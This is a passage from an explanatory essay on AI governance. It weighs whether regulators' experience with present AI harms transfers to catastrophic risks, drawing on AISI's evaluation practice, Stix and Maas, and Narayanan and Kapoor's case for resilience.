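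Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said testers can avoid typing classified information into a company's system by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. He argued that a model that can design advanced experiments with the harmless virus can do the same with the dangerous one. This reduces the need for secrecy during the test, but someone still has to know which harmless task is a good substitute.

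The sceptics' contrast fits consumer and privacy authorities best. Medicines regulators judge a drug before it goes on sale, and financial regulators use stress tests to prepare for crises that have not happened. AISI compared its uplift studies to randomised controlled trials, the standard way to test a drug. Experience in regulating medicines or finance could therefore be more useful than experience with misleading advertisements.

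Prunkl and Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), according to Stix and Maas, distinguishes four ways in which present and future risks differ: how capable the AI is, what effects it has, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. A small fraud and an attack on a power grid might use the same hacking skill but differ greatly in the damage they do. Biased career advice has much less in common with either. On this view, experience with cybercrime should carry over to catastrophic risks better than experience with bias, and a general answer about "everyday harms" will hide that difference.

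Irving told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence. So sceptics can show that the new bodies use more suitable methods than consumer regulators do, but not that those methods would catch every dangerous model.

### Published positions on shared and separate institutions

People who want to connect present and long-term risks mostly propose cooperation, not a single institution. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that the two sets of issues are connected. Research, policies and collaborations on a range of issues now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, they argued, and long-term forecasting could help people who work on present harms. Their claim is that early choices have lasting effects, which could be true even if a privacy investigator never learns to test a frontier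 model.

Stix and Maas proposed that the two communities use an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement between people who support the same policy for different reasons. For example, two researchers might both want more caution about publishing AI research, one because criminals could misuse it and the other because she fears the open development of much more advanced systems. They can agree on this without first settling which danger matters more.

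Stix and Maas acknowledged that agreements that leave the parties' disagreements unresolved can be brittle. The British and American mandates of 2023 resembled this kind of agreement, and both governments left bias out of their institutes' new tasks in 2025. Stix and Maas also warned against agreeing only on vague principles, such as "responsible AI", and recommended concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests. The UK institute's mandate listed bias as a subject but did not commit future governments to any particular test for it.

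The best-known case for relying on many ordinary institutions is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience means that society can withstand harm from any source and recover from it. In cybersecurity, for example, organisations can test systems automatically, install fixes faster and pay people to report flaws. To guard against biological attacks, companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can track dangerous materials.

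This supports a different kind of transfer. A hospital that protects itself against ordinary hackers is also better prepared for an AI-assisted attack, even if its staff cannot evaluate an AI model. But security teams and laboratories have much of the relevant experience, rather than consumer or privacy regulators.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies release. They judged such action by whether it responds to harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They thought restrictions on models would gain only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up with the best closed ones.

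They did not object to all frontier testing. They considered voluntary tests before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders more time. Their position is therefore compatible with a specialised institute, provided governments also invest in everyone who would have to withstand an attack.

They disagree with the sceptics mainly about continuity. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that some of their policy conclusions may be right but rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool. Its author argues that gradual effects would not prove that AI is continuous with past technologies. This objection also weakens the transfer claim, because slow adoption gives institutions time but does not ensure that their experience fits the new danger.

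The case for resilience is also compatible with regulating everyday harms. A legal scholar noted in Jotwell, an online journal, that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against aggressive safety laws does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in existing institutions has limits too. In a slide presentation with the same title as the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". In their 2026 essay, he and Kapoor called the US government's work on resilience underwhelming. They wanted governments to build the capacity of ordinary institutions and did not claim that it was already sufficient.

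The published case for separate institutes is partly practical. Araujo and colleagues mostly favoured institutes without regulatory duties, but they also saw benefits in putting experts and regulatory powers in the same agency, because the experts could make the rules technically sounder. They thought some duplication was not wasteful, because a second body can catch what the first misses and help other agencies develop their own specialists.

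In 2024, the British government planned to put its institute on a statutory footing, which the institute said would help give it "the power and independence" it needed. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute still had no regulatory power and that companies did not tell its researchers how they trained their leading models.
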